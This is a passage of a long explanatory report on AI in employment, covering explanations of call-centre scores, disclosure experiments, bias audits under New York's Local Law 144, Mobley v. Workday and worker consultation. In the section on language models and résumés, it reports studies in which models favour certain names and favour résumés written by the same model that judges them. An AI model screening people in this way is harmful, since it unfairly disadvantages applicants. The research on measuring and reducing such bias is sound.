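### A low score, explained well and badly

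Suppose an agent on the evening shift averages 61 in a month, and the company warns anyone below 65. Accuracy makes up 50% of the score, tone 30% and length 20%. The agent averaged 80 for accuracy, 50 for tone and 30 for length, which gives 40 + 15 + 6 = 61.

The length score is low because 320 of the agent's 800 calls were about power cuts and ran so long that they scored zero. The other 480 calls averaged 50 for length. If the company left out the power-cut calls, and the averages for accuracy and tone stayed the same, the total would be 40 + 15 + 10 = 65 and there would be no warning.

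| What the agent needs | Empty version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "Calls may be subject to automated analysis." | "A program scores every call. Supervisors use your monthly average when they decide on warnings." |
| Data and criteria | "We use a range of quality indicators." | "The program uses the recording and transcript. Accuracy counts for 50%, tone 30% and length 20%. The threshold is 65." |
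| Reasons | "Your performance was below expectations." | "You averaged 61. Your 320 calls about power cuts scored zero for length; without them you would have reached 65. Of the 15 agents below the threshold, 12 work evenings." |
| Challenge | "Please raise any concerns with your manager." | "A supervisor who did not issue the warning will listen to calls you choose, reply within ten days and can cancel it." |

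The usable version fits in a short email and reveals none of the vendor's code. The agent would also have passed with a tone score of 64, but the company can't tell the agent how to raise it from 50. Unless tests with different voices show how, the company should leave tone out of the scores it uses for warnings.

Real notices often resemble the empty version. *Recruitment rewired* (2026), a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws on evidence from more than 30 employers about automated hiring. One employer used a tool that scored each application against the job profile, but the employer's privacy policy said only that screening "may be automated". Other employers sent candidates to the vendor's privacy information instead of providing their own, according to the report's chapter *Transparency and safeguards*. The ICO saw little evidence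 that employers explained the logic of their tools or said how accurate the tools were.

Another employer had a chatbot interview candidates and used AI to decide who advanced. Its emails told candidates they had a right to human intervention, but the company had no process for handling requests for it. These employers all volunteered to talk to the regulator, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

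### What happens when workers know about the AI

If disclosure also made people work better, employers would have a selfish reason to offer it. Experiments on whether it does have produced conflicting results, partly because they tested different kinds of disclosure.

The most encouraging result comes from a 15-day experiment in an Alibaba warehouse, where workers collect items from shelves according to a pick list. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned half of the workers to get their lists by scanning a barcode, as if an algorithm had chosen the lists. The other half got theirs from a person, who Olin Blog (2021) says was secretly following the same algorithm.

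Workers who thought an algorithm assigned their work were 17.9% more productive, or 15.6% after adjustment for workers' characteristics, the time of day and the actual workload, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*. They also rated the process about one standard deviation fairer. Only 50 workers took part, but a second experiment with different warehouse workers produced similar results.

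Nobody explained the algorithm to these workers, and both groups got equally difficult lists. Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* attributes the gain to workers' belief in a fair process, whether or not the assignments were fairer. The experiment shows that workers don't always resent an algorithm, especially if they suspect a human boss has favourites. It gives employers no reason to explain how the algorithm works, and it may even tempt them to advertise an algorithm as fair without checking.

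Assigning a list of items is also less personal than judging how someone speaks to customers. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment closer to the scoring program, in a call centre at an Asian financial company where 265 new employees phoned borrowers to collect overdue payments. For a month, each employee received a daily email that pointed out mistakes in the previous day's calls and suggested better wording.

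The company randomised both who wrote the feedback and whom it named as the author, so it told about half of the employees the wrong author. The table gives the average amount each employee collected per day, in local currency.

| Who wrote the feedback | Employees told it was a manager | Employees told it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | 10,489 | 9,994 |
| AI | 11,882 | 11,212 |

Employees with AI feedback collected 12.9% more than those with managers' feedback, apparently because the AI found more mistakes. Regardless of its actual source, employees who believed their feedback came from AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager. In a later survey, the employees who believed it came from AI also reported less trust in the feedback and more fear of losing their jobs to AI.

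When employers disclosed the source of feedback, AI feedback led to about 7% more money than human feedback. But the most profitable choice was to use AI and say that the feedback came from a manager. A rule requiring notice would therefore forbid a profitable practice, which not every people-first principle does.

Disclosure might do less harm if the company explained more. Employees in this experiment learned only that "the AI feedback system" had assessed them, not what it was for or whether it threatened their jobs. Tong and colleagues recommend explaining the purpose and scope of such systems, but they didn't test whether this helps.

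They also suggest giving AI feedback to veterans and human feedback to novices, because disclosure did less harm among employees who had been at the company longer. That goes well beyond their data, since everyone in the experiment was on probation and the longest-serving had been there for seven months.

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a third experiment, which tested whether people follow advice more readily when they can see how an algorithm reached it. Staff at a fashion company decided how many products to send to each store. For half of the decisions, they received recommendations from a simple weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the rest, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model, which used 16 weeks of sales along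 with promotions and holidays and was much harder to understand.

In a study by DeStefano and colleagues, staff accepted more recommendations from a model they couldn't understand than from a simple formula, and their results were better with the model. When the formula recommended something surprising, staff made up reasons why it was wrong and overruled it, which led to empty shelves and lower revenue. The study's term for this is overconfident troubleshooting.

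The tools differed in more than their opacity. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* explains that staff knew respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model, which made them more willing to trust it. The result therefore at least partly supports involving workers. At Zara, another fashion company, clearer feedback reduced second-guessing of a pricing tool. IESE, a Spanish business school, reports that the managers who used to override the tool most began to follow it more. But the feedback showed managers how much revenue they had earned, not how the tool worked.

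Neither fashion company was using its algorithm to judge staff. An employer explains a sales forecast so that people will follow good advice, whereas an agent wants a warning explained to find out whether it is wrong. More disagreement with the program may be a failure in the stockroom but the purpose of an explanation in a disciplinary case. Still, the fashion staff were overconfident, and agents will sometimes be sure that a sound score is mistaken, so someone else has to check it.

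### Gaming and trade secrets

Employers often object that workers will exploit the rules if they know them. Call-center agents who learn that long calls lose points could hurry customers off the phone or transfer difficult calls to colleagues.

For *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Rahman spent more than three years studying a platform where clients hire freelancers. Rahman explains in a Marxist Sociology Blog post, *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), that nearly everyone had learned to get close to a perfect five-star rating, so clients could learn very little from the ratings. The platform replaced the ratings with a score whose criteria it kept secret.

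The secret score helped to tell freelancers apart, and its secrecy stopped one kind of gaming, but it was useless as guidance. Scores rose or fell at the end of a project for reasons that even the most successful freelancers couldn't identify. Some experimented to find out what worked, while others took on less work through the platform. Secrecy also encouraged freelancers who depended on the platform and had lost points to try to persuade clients to deal with them elsewhere, which cost the platform its fee.

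Hiding the criteria may not prevent gaming. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people online to write captions for 20 images. They told some that ChatGPT would judge the captions and others that a graduate student would. Both groups knew that captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate, but not how the judge would apply those criteria.

The people with the AI judge wrote longer captions in less time, and their captions were worse than others of the same length. They were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, as measured mainly by whether they pasted in text. They adapted to the judge without learning any of its internal rules, so an employer hoping to prevent this would have to hide the AI altogether.

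A better reply to the objection is that the effect of gaming depends on the criterion. An agent who raises the accuracy score by learning the tariffs is doing the job. If agents improve their length score by cutting customers off, they have shown that the measure is bad, and the company should change it, perhaps by counting whether the customer has to call again.

The objection is stronger when a system looks for dishonesty. If the call centre announced exactly which pattern of calls triggers a fraud investigation, a dishonest agent would avoid that pattern. But the company can tell people the main criteria without publishing every threshold. According to Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, EU rules require online platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings but not details that would let people manipulate the rankings. The ICO likewise says that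 employers can tell candidates how they use a tool, how accurate it is and what safeguards exist without helping anyone to cheat.

Trade secrets are an even weaker excuse. An agent contesting a warning needs to know about the 320 calls and the threshold, and neither would help a competitor copy the software. If a union needs more detail to test the program properly, Privacy International suggests sharing it in confidence under a collective agreement, or giving approved groups access to a test version.

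### Explanation with and without a right to challenge

Disclosure alone gives workers information they can act on only in limited ways. An agent who knows the weights can concentrate on accuracy, look for another job or complain to colleagues, but can't get a warning cancelled. Privacy International calls transparency and explanations a necessary step but "not a silver bullet".

A right to challenge also achieves little without disclosure. An agent who knows only that their performance was "below expectations" can say that the warning feels unfair, but the supervisor has nothing specific to check. With the full explanation, the agent can ask the supervisor to look at 320 calls and decide whether a power cut should count against the agent who answers them.

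The company also needs to have kept the evidence. Wang describes freelancers whose invitations gradually stop coming, with no single decision that they can contest. The cause might be the algorithm, lower demand or clients' preferences, and only dated records of rankings and available work could show which. Similarly, if the call centre used scores to offer the best shifts, an agent might slowly lose them over six months without ever receiving a decision to appeal against.

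There is little direct evidence that the combination works. The warehouse, feedback and fashion experiments measured productivity or the quality of decisions, and none tested a right of appeal. Employers almost always told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely queried or contested a decision. The ICO could not explain why. Candidates may have accepted the decisions, not known that they could object, or seen no point in arguing with a company that had already turned them down. Employees on probation might be just as reluctant to complain about a supervisor.

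A challenge is less risky when it doesn't depend on one agent. A successful appeal would cancel only one warning, and the evening shift would face the same problem after the next storm. But 12 of the 15 agents below the threshold work evenings, which no agent could discover from their own score, and this gives their union a reason to demand a different length rule for everyone.

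## Biased systems: whether testing and audits reduce discrimination

An explanation can show a rejected applicant which answers lowered their score, but someone has to compare results across groups to find out whether the call centre's ranking program rejects people of their ethnic group more often than others. Under fairness principles, employers should therefore test their systems for unequal effects, and New York City has required some employers to publish the results of such tests since 2023. Testing reduces discrimination only if the employer measures the right thing and acts on bad results.

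### How bias gets into a program

If the vendor trained the ranking program on ten years of the call centre's hiring records, and recruiters in those years favoured people who resembled them, the program will favour résumés like the ones those recruiters picked. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool for this reason. The company had trained it on past résumés, most of them from men, and the tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's".

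Deleting sex and ethnicity from the records is not enough to prevent discrimination, because other details can stand in for such characteristics. A postcode may indicate ethnicity, a graduation year indicates age, and a gap of several years between jobs is more common among mothers.

A program can also make more mistakes about one group than another. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested transcription systems from five technology companies and found an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are now old, but any difference that remains in the call centre's transcripts would lower some agents' accuracy scores.

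Even accurate predictions can be unfair if a hiring program is trained to predict the wrong outcome. A company might train it to find applicants who will stay for two years. If parents of young children tend to leave because supervisors change shifts at short notice, the program will rank parents low. It would be right about who leaves, but the cause would be the rota, which the company could change.

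### What an employer would have to do

None of these faults is obvious from the program's scores, so the company would have to test the program before letting it reject anyone. A vendor's assurance is a poor substitute, because the effect depends on who applies and where the company sets its cut-off. Two groups may reach the top half of the ranking at the same rate but the top 5% at very different rates. The company would also have to repeat the test while it uses the program, because the applicants, the jobs and the model all change.

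If the test finds a gap, the company should look for a less discriminatory alternative, another way to achieve the same purpose with a smaller gap. For example, the program could predict who will solve customers' problems instead of who will stay. If no alternative removes the gap, the company has to show that what it measures matters for the job. A test of spoken English would exclude recent immigrants at a higher rate than other applicants, but a call centre could justify it if the pass mark was no higher than the calls require.

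If the company cannot remove or justify the gap, it should not use the program. This makes fairness a real limit, because the company might have to give up software that saves its recruiters hundreds of hours.

### Working out the gap

Suppose 500 applicants from one ethnic group and 300 from another apply to the call centre in a year. The program passes 200 of the first group and 90 of the second, so the selection rates are 40% and 30%. The adverse impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, which gives 0.75.

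American enforcement agencies have generally treated a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. But *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency enforcing many workplace discrimination laws, also calls this guideline "merely a rule of thumb". The ratio doesn't account for the number of applicants, and when there are few, a low ratio can easily be due to chance.

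To check this, the company can compare the gap with its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance. Overall, 290 of the 800 applicants passed, or 36.25%. The standard error is the square root of 0.3625 × 0.6375 × (1/500 + 1/300), which is about 0.035. The gap of 0.10 is about 2.85 standard errors. If the program treated the groups alike, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 200 times.

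| Case | First group | Second group | Ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full year | 200 of 500 (40%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 0.75 | 2.85 |
| Six more people pass in the second group | 200 of 500 (40%) | 96 of 300 (32%) | 0.80 | 2.27 |
| A tenth of the applicants | 20 of 50 (40%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

With a tenth of the applicants, the ratio is still 0.75, but chance would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time, so a small employer could fail the guideline by bad luck. The middle row shows that six more passes would satisfy the guideline, but the remaining gap would still be hard to attribute to chance. An employer that cares about fairness needs both the ratio and the probability that chance would produce the gap, whereas one that cares only about the guideline can work out exactly how many more applicants to pass.

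### Why fairness measures conflict

The ratio compares how many people pass in each group. The company might instead compare the program's mistakes, and the two comparisons can give different answers.

Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and 60 in the first group but 30 in the second would do the job well. The program passes 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones in both groups, so its error rates are equal. It passes 56 people from the first group (48 suitable and 8 unsuitable) and 38 from the second (24 and 14). The impact ratio is 0.68, well below the guideline. A pass is also weaker evidence of suitability in the second group, where 63% of those who pass are suitable, against 86% in the first.

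The company could equalise the selection rates by passing 56 people from each group. But the second group has only 30 suitable applicants, so at least 26 of its 70 unsuitable applicants would have to pass. The error rates would then no longer be equal, because at least 37% of unsuitable applicants would pass in the second group, compared with 20% in the first.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a risk score can't both mean the same thing in every group and make equally large errors about each, unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same proportion of suitable people. Better software therefore can't generally remove the conflict between these two goals.

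This doesn't excuse every gap. The company's only evidence that 60 and 30 applicants are "suitable" is some record, such as supervisors' ratings, which may be biased too. The company has to choose a measure of fairness and give its reasons before it sees the results. Otherwise it can pick whichever measure makes the program look best.

### What language models do with résumés

The clearest experiments on language models change only the name on a résumé. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations to test models that rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons, and names associated with women in only 11%.

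In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that several leading language models looked unbiased in simple hiring tests, but favoured Black over white candidates and women over men when the tests included realistic details, such as a description of the employer and an instruction to be selective. Interview rates differed by up to 12%. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably reduce the bias.

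Arcuschin and colleagues found smaller gaps, of 3 to 5 percentage points. All these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, so the sizes may be out of date. The results also differ on whether AI favours men or women, so the call centre can't look up the answer. It has to test its own model with its own instructions and job advertisements.

Models can also favour their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) simulated hiring in 24 occupations and found that applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model that judged them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. No anti-discrimination law protects people who write their own résumés, and an audit by race and sex could miss the problem. The researchers more than halved the bias through simple changes that made it harder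 for a model to recognise its own text, so employers have an inexpensive, less discriminatory alternative.

Human review offers limited protection. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified candidates of different races, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time. The recruiters at the call centre might be fair on their own and still pass on the ranking program's bias.

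### The recruiters it would replace

Human recruiters discriminate too, so a biased program may still be an improvement. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 of America's largest companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points compared with distinctively white names. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost replies.

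A program with a small bias would therefore help applicants to the most discriminatory of these companies and harm applicants to the least discriminatory. A widely sold program could also reject the same person at hundreds of employers, whereas a prejudiced recruiter rejects people at only one.

The strongest evidence in AI's favour comes from a business much like the call centre. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed the interviews and test scores and decided whom to hire.

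Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by humans. They were also 18% more likely to start work, and 17% more of them were still there after 30 days. The AI interviews drew out more information relevant to the job. Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI. About half as many applicants reported gender discrimination after AI interviews as after human ones.

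The result is good news for applicants, but it concerns only who asks the interview questions. People still made every hiring decision, and the experiment did not test a program that ranks or rejects applicants. The discrimination figure is also based on what applicants felt, which is useful to know but is not an impact ratio. An employer could reasonably cite the study to defend AI interviews, but would still have to test any program it uses to rank applicants.

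### New York City's audit law

Researchers did the testing in most of these experiments, but New York City's Local Law 144 shows what happens when a government requires employers to arrange it. The city council passed the law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

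An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer posts a summary on its website. The employer must also notify candidates and tell them how to request a different selection process, but it has to offer one only if another law requires it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

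The law sets no minimum ratio, so the call centre could publish its figure of 0.75, change nothing and still comply. Lawmakers hoped that publishing the results would lead job seekers to avoid employers with bad ones and employers to look for fairer tools. The law also does not require audits to cover age or disability.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the call centre said its recruiters gave the ranking no more weight than their own reading of a résumé, it could decide it needed no audit.

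In late 2023, 155 student investigators for the *Null Compliance* study looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, searching as a job seeker might and spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it isn't typical of all employers.

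A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may not use such a tool or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. The study calls this "null compliance". When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, so the law did change its conduct there.

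Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios, about 2%, were below 0.8. But people who work in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have good reason to withhold a low ratio, because publishing it could help a rejected applicant sue, and the damages could exceed the city's fines.

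Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to, because the 13 distinct reports in that study contained about 30 ratios each, and an audit counts toward the 53% if even one of its ratios is below 0.8.

The larger study gives more reason to doubt the audits. In 83% of them, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 100 people applied to the call centre without stating their ethnicity, and all belonged to the second group. If the program had rejected them all, that group's selection rate would be 90 out of 400, and the ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.56. If it had passed them all, the ratio would rise to 1.19. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how many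 applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others, 28% would have been below 0.8.

Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law lets auditors use test data when they have too few real results, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Employers that use the same tool may also pool their data, so an employer can post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that an audit may leave out particular periods if it discloses the choice.

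Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints to find offenders, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

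The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, names algorithmic decision-making as one of the department's priorities and advises companies to list their automated employment tools now. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but the city still couldn't penalise an employer under this law for a low ratio that the employer had properly published.

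Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, because there is no record of how the same employers' tools performed beforehand and most employers have published nothing since. The law is a fair test of mandatory disclosure with wide exceptions, but its results are weak evidence about audits in general. According to the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026), Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI use since January 2026 and has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions. Because of that prohibition, an Illinois employer can't comply merely by publishing a bad result.

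### Mobley v. Workday

Rejected applicants can also go to court, and the leading American case shows how hard it is to prove bias from outside. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, alleging that its recommendation tools disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability. According to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), he and four other applicants over 40 say the tools reflect employers' biases and learned from flawed data.

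Workday did not employ or reject any of them. Mobley argues it is liable as the employers' agent, and in July 2024 the court let the claims go ahead (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). In May 2025 the judge, Rita Lin, provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim. The standard at that stage is low, and courts take "a more exacting look" once both sides have gathered evidence, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025).

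In June 2026 a judge ruled that Workday does not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protects it. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* also reports that the plaintiffs kept their claims under California law, and that in July the court refused Workday an early appeal against a ruling that allowed disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law. The privilege ruling shows that a company can test its tools voluntarily, involve its lawyers and keep the results from the people the tools affect. Privilege may encourage honest testing, since a bad result can't be used against the company, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how the company responded to the results.

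More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers made the decisions, that each employer switches on and configures the features itself, and that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the hiring data doesn't record it.

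Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people join such a case after employers reject or ignore them, so their accounts would look alike even if the software had made rejection more common. Comparing rejection rates would be more informative, but it would require applicants' ages, which the data lacks.

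The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. If Workday succeeds, applicants may have to argue their case separately for each employer, which few people rejected for a single job could afford.

### The retreat from disparate impact

Mobley's case depends on the disparate impact rule, which the federal government has stopped enforcing. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a group even though nobody intended it to. Traditionally, workers had to show that a specific practice caused a significant statistical gap. The employer could respond that the practice served a legitimate business purpose, but the workers could still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed. A careful employer would take roughly the same steps itself.

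According to a letter from the Democratic congressman Bobby Scott to the EEOC's chair, the agency announced in September 2025 that it would end its disparate-impact investigations, following an executive order from President Trump. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressed employers to make decisions based on race.

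*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the narrower rule the office prefers. An employer would have to show only that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Workers would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well.

Under that rule, the call centre could probably keep the program that ranks parents low. Hiring people who will stay for two years is convenient, even if they stay only because they can put up with the rota. An alternative that halved the gap but chose slightly worse agents would not count.

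Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former leaders of the agencies that enforce these laws have published a reply. They argue that decades of Supreme Court decisions treat the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible, and they criticise the office for relying on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The office's opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind courts or repeal a statute. Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* notes that disparate-impact claims remain available under federal and state law. Workers can therefore still sue, although they have lost a public enforcer.

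The four-fifths guideline may also lose its official standing. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which tell employers how to show that a test with an adverse impact is related to the job. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the agency's timetable called for final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

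Employers could go on using the same arithmetic if the guidelines were rescinded. The proposal to end the EEOC's reporting and recordkeeping requirements may do more practical damage. Missing data already weakened New York's audits and the age claim against Workday. If employers record less about who applies and who gets hired, even a company that wants to know whether its program discriminates will find it harder to tell.

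## Whether workers and firms do better when workers have a say

An audit may show that the call centre's ranking program rejects too many people from one group, but managers still decide what to do about it. They also decide what reviewers may overturn and what agents may see. Giving workers a say would affect all of these decisions, and every people-first statement calls for it in some form. Whether anyone is better off depends a good deal on which form it takes.

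### Four kinds of say

Suppose the company plans to base 20% of each agent's score on call length, and agents on the evening shift know that calls about power cuts run long. If the company only has to inform its agents, it tells them about the rule before the program starts. They can prepare or complain, but the company has already decided.

If the company has to consult employees, it must ask for their views while it can still change the program. An agent might explain that nearly every power-cut call would score zero, which the vendor and the managers may not have known. The company can then leave those calls out or keep the program as it is. AlgorithmWatch CH (2023), a Swiss group that campaigns on the use of algorithms, lists consultation as a separate level of participation from information because consultation gives the employer the employees' opinion, rather than just telling employees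 what the employer has decided.

With a veto, workers' representatives could stop the program until the company dropped the length rule. German law gives powers of this kind to works councils, committees elected by a workplace's employees. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) describes powers ranging from consultation on new technology to joint decisions on workplace monitoring and performance pay. Works councils can also veto dismissals, although a labour court can overrule them. A German works council would therefore have more power over the scoring program, which monitors agents and affects their bonuses, than over a drafting program that recorded nothing about them.

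In collective bargaining, a union negotiates a binding contract that can cover many matters at once. The agents' union might accept the scoring program if the company kept scores out of disciplinary cases and promised that nobody would lose a job to the drafting program for two years. The union's bargaining power depends on what it can threaten, so a company that could easily replace striking agents would offer less.

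Stronger rights also have bigger drawbacks. A works council could use its veto to hold up a program that would help most agents and customers, perhaps to win a concession on something else.

Employers say that consultation is common. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about algorithmic management. According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives. That figure comes from managers, and workers at the same firms might not agree that they were consulted. The paper adds that more research is needed on how well measures such as consultation work. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* concludes from the same survey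 that protections for workers are inadequate, though TUAC has an interest in that conclusion because it represents trade unions at the OECD.

### Two British surveys

The Pissarides Review, a three-year research programme led by the Nobel prize-winning economist Christopher Pissarides, asked British executives and employees separately about technology at work, and the two groups gave rather different impressions.

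Hayton, Rohenkohl and colleagues (2023), in *What drives UK firms to adopt AI and robotics*, report the survey of 1,012 senior executives. To measure high-involvement management, which means informing, consulting and training employees and giving them discretion in their work, they had executives rate statements about their own firms. One statement was that the firm let employees or their representatives "influence the final decision" on new technology. The 864 executives whose firms had recently introduced AI, robots or other automation also said how they expected it to affect the quality of a typical affected employee's job. About 69% expected an improvement and 5% a decline.

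Executives who reported more worker involvement expected better effects on job quality and also reported more new jobs. But the correlation between involvement and job quality was only 0.192, which means the two measures shared less than 4% of their variation. When a firm's involvement score was one standard deviation higher, its executive rated the effect on job quality about 0.16 points higher on average, on a five-point scale.

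Even this small link may be exaggerated, because the same person answered both questions, and some executives may have rated everything more highly. Executives who thought highly of their own management also tended to think highly of the technology, and that correlation was three times as large, at 0.576. Hayton and colleagues accept that any causal reading of their survey is speculative. Their sample also over-represents large firms, and they finished collecting answers within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

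In *To help or hinder?*, Zhou, Leiva-Granados and colleagues used answers from 4,853 employees to study whether an employee-centred approach to personnel policy improves the effects of technology. It often did for established digital tools, from which employees in supportive workplaces got more flexibility, more learning, more use of their own ideas and a better quality of life. But newer technologies often made jobs less secure and may have made work more repetitive, even in supportive workplaces.

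| | Executives (Hayton and colleagues) | Employees (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,012 | 4,853 |
| What they judged | The expected effect on a typical employee's job | Their own jobs and wellbeing |
| Technology | AI, robots and other automation together | Digital tools, AI, wearable devices and robots |
| Result where management involved or supported employees | Slightly better expected job quality | More benefit from older tools, but no reliable protection from the harms of newer ones |

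Both groups could be right. An executive who gives one answer for every kind of automation may be averaging a popular scheduling tool with an unpopular monitoring program. Executives and workers also notice different things. The call centre's director might notice that agents type fewer routine replies, while an agent notices that a program scores every call. They might also describe the same consultation differently, if the director remembers holding a meeting and the agent remembers that the company had already signed the contract by then.

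*The Pissarides Review into the Future of Work and Wellbeing* (2025), the final report of the Institute for the Future of Work's review, found that new workplace technologies were consistently associated with anxiety and insecurity, and that automation could make work more routine and more intense and give workers less discretion. Employees can be mistaken too. They may blame new software for insecurity they feel because their employer is losing customers, or fear losing jobs that they end up keeping.

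A German survey makes a cleaner comparison because it asked both sides at the same companies. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports interviews with managers at 440 companies in 2025 and with works council members at 233 of them. When these were combined with answers from the previous year, 76% of managers but only 62% of works council members thought AI raised productivity. Works council members were also somewhat more likely to expect more intense work and less autonomy. But they reported more acceptance of AI among employees than managers did (40% against 25% in 2025).

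Workers are the better source on the quality of their jobs, and their answers give little support to the idea that good management makes any new technology safe. But neither British survey isolates the effect of having a say. Only 3 of the 22 items in Hayton and colleagues' measure concern consultation about new technology, and the rest cover things like training and discretion. The OECD's *AI and work* also reports that training and consultation are associated with better outcomes for workers. An employer that consults its staff probably treats them well in other ways too, and it is hard to tell from a survey taken at one time which of these helped.

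### A consultation in three German factories

An experiment can more easily separate the effects of consultation from those of other good treatment. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), written for the OECD, describes a laboratory experiment held inside three German manufacturing firms, with workers as participants. It used a simulated algorithmic management system that could be changed in ways that affected both the firm's productivity and the workers' job quality.

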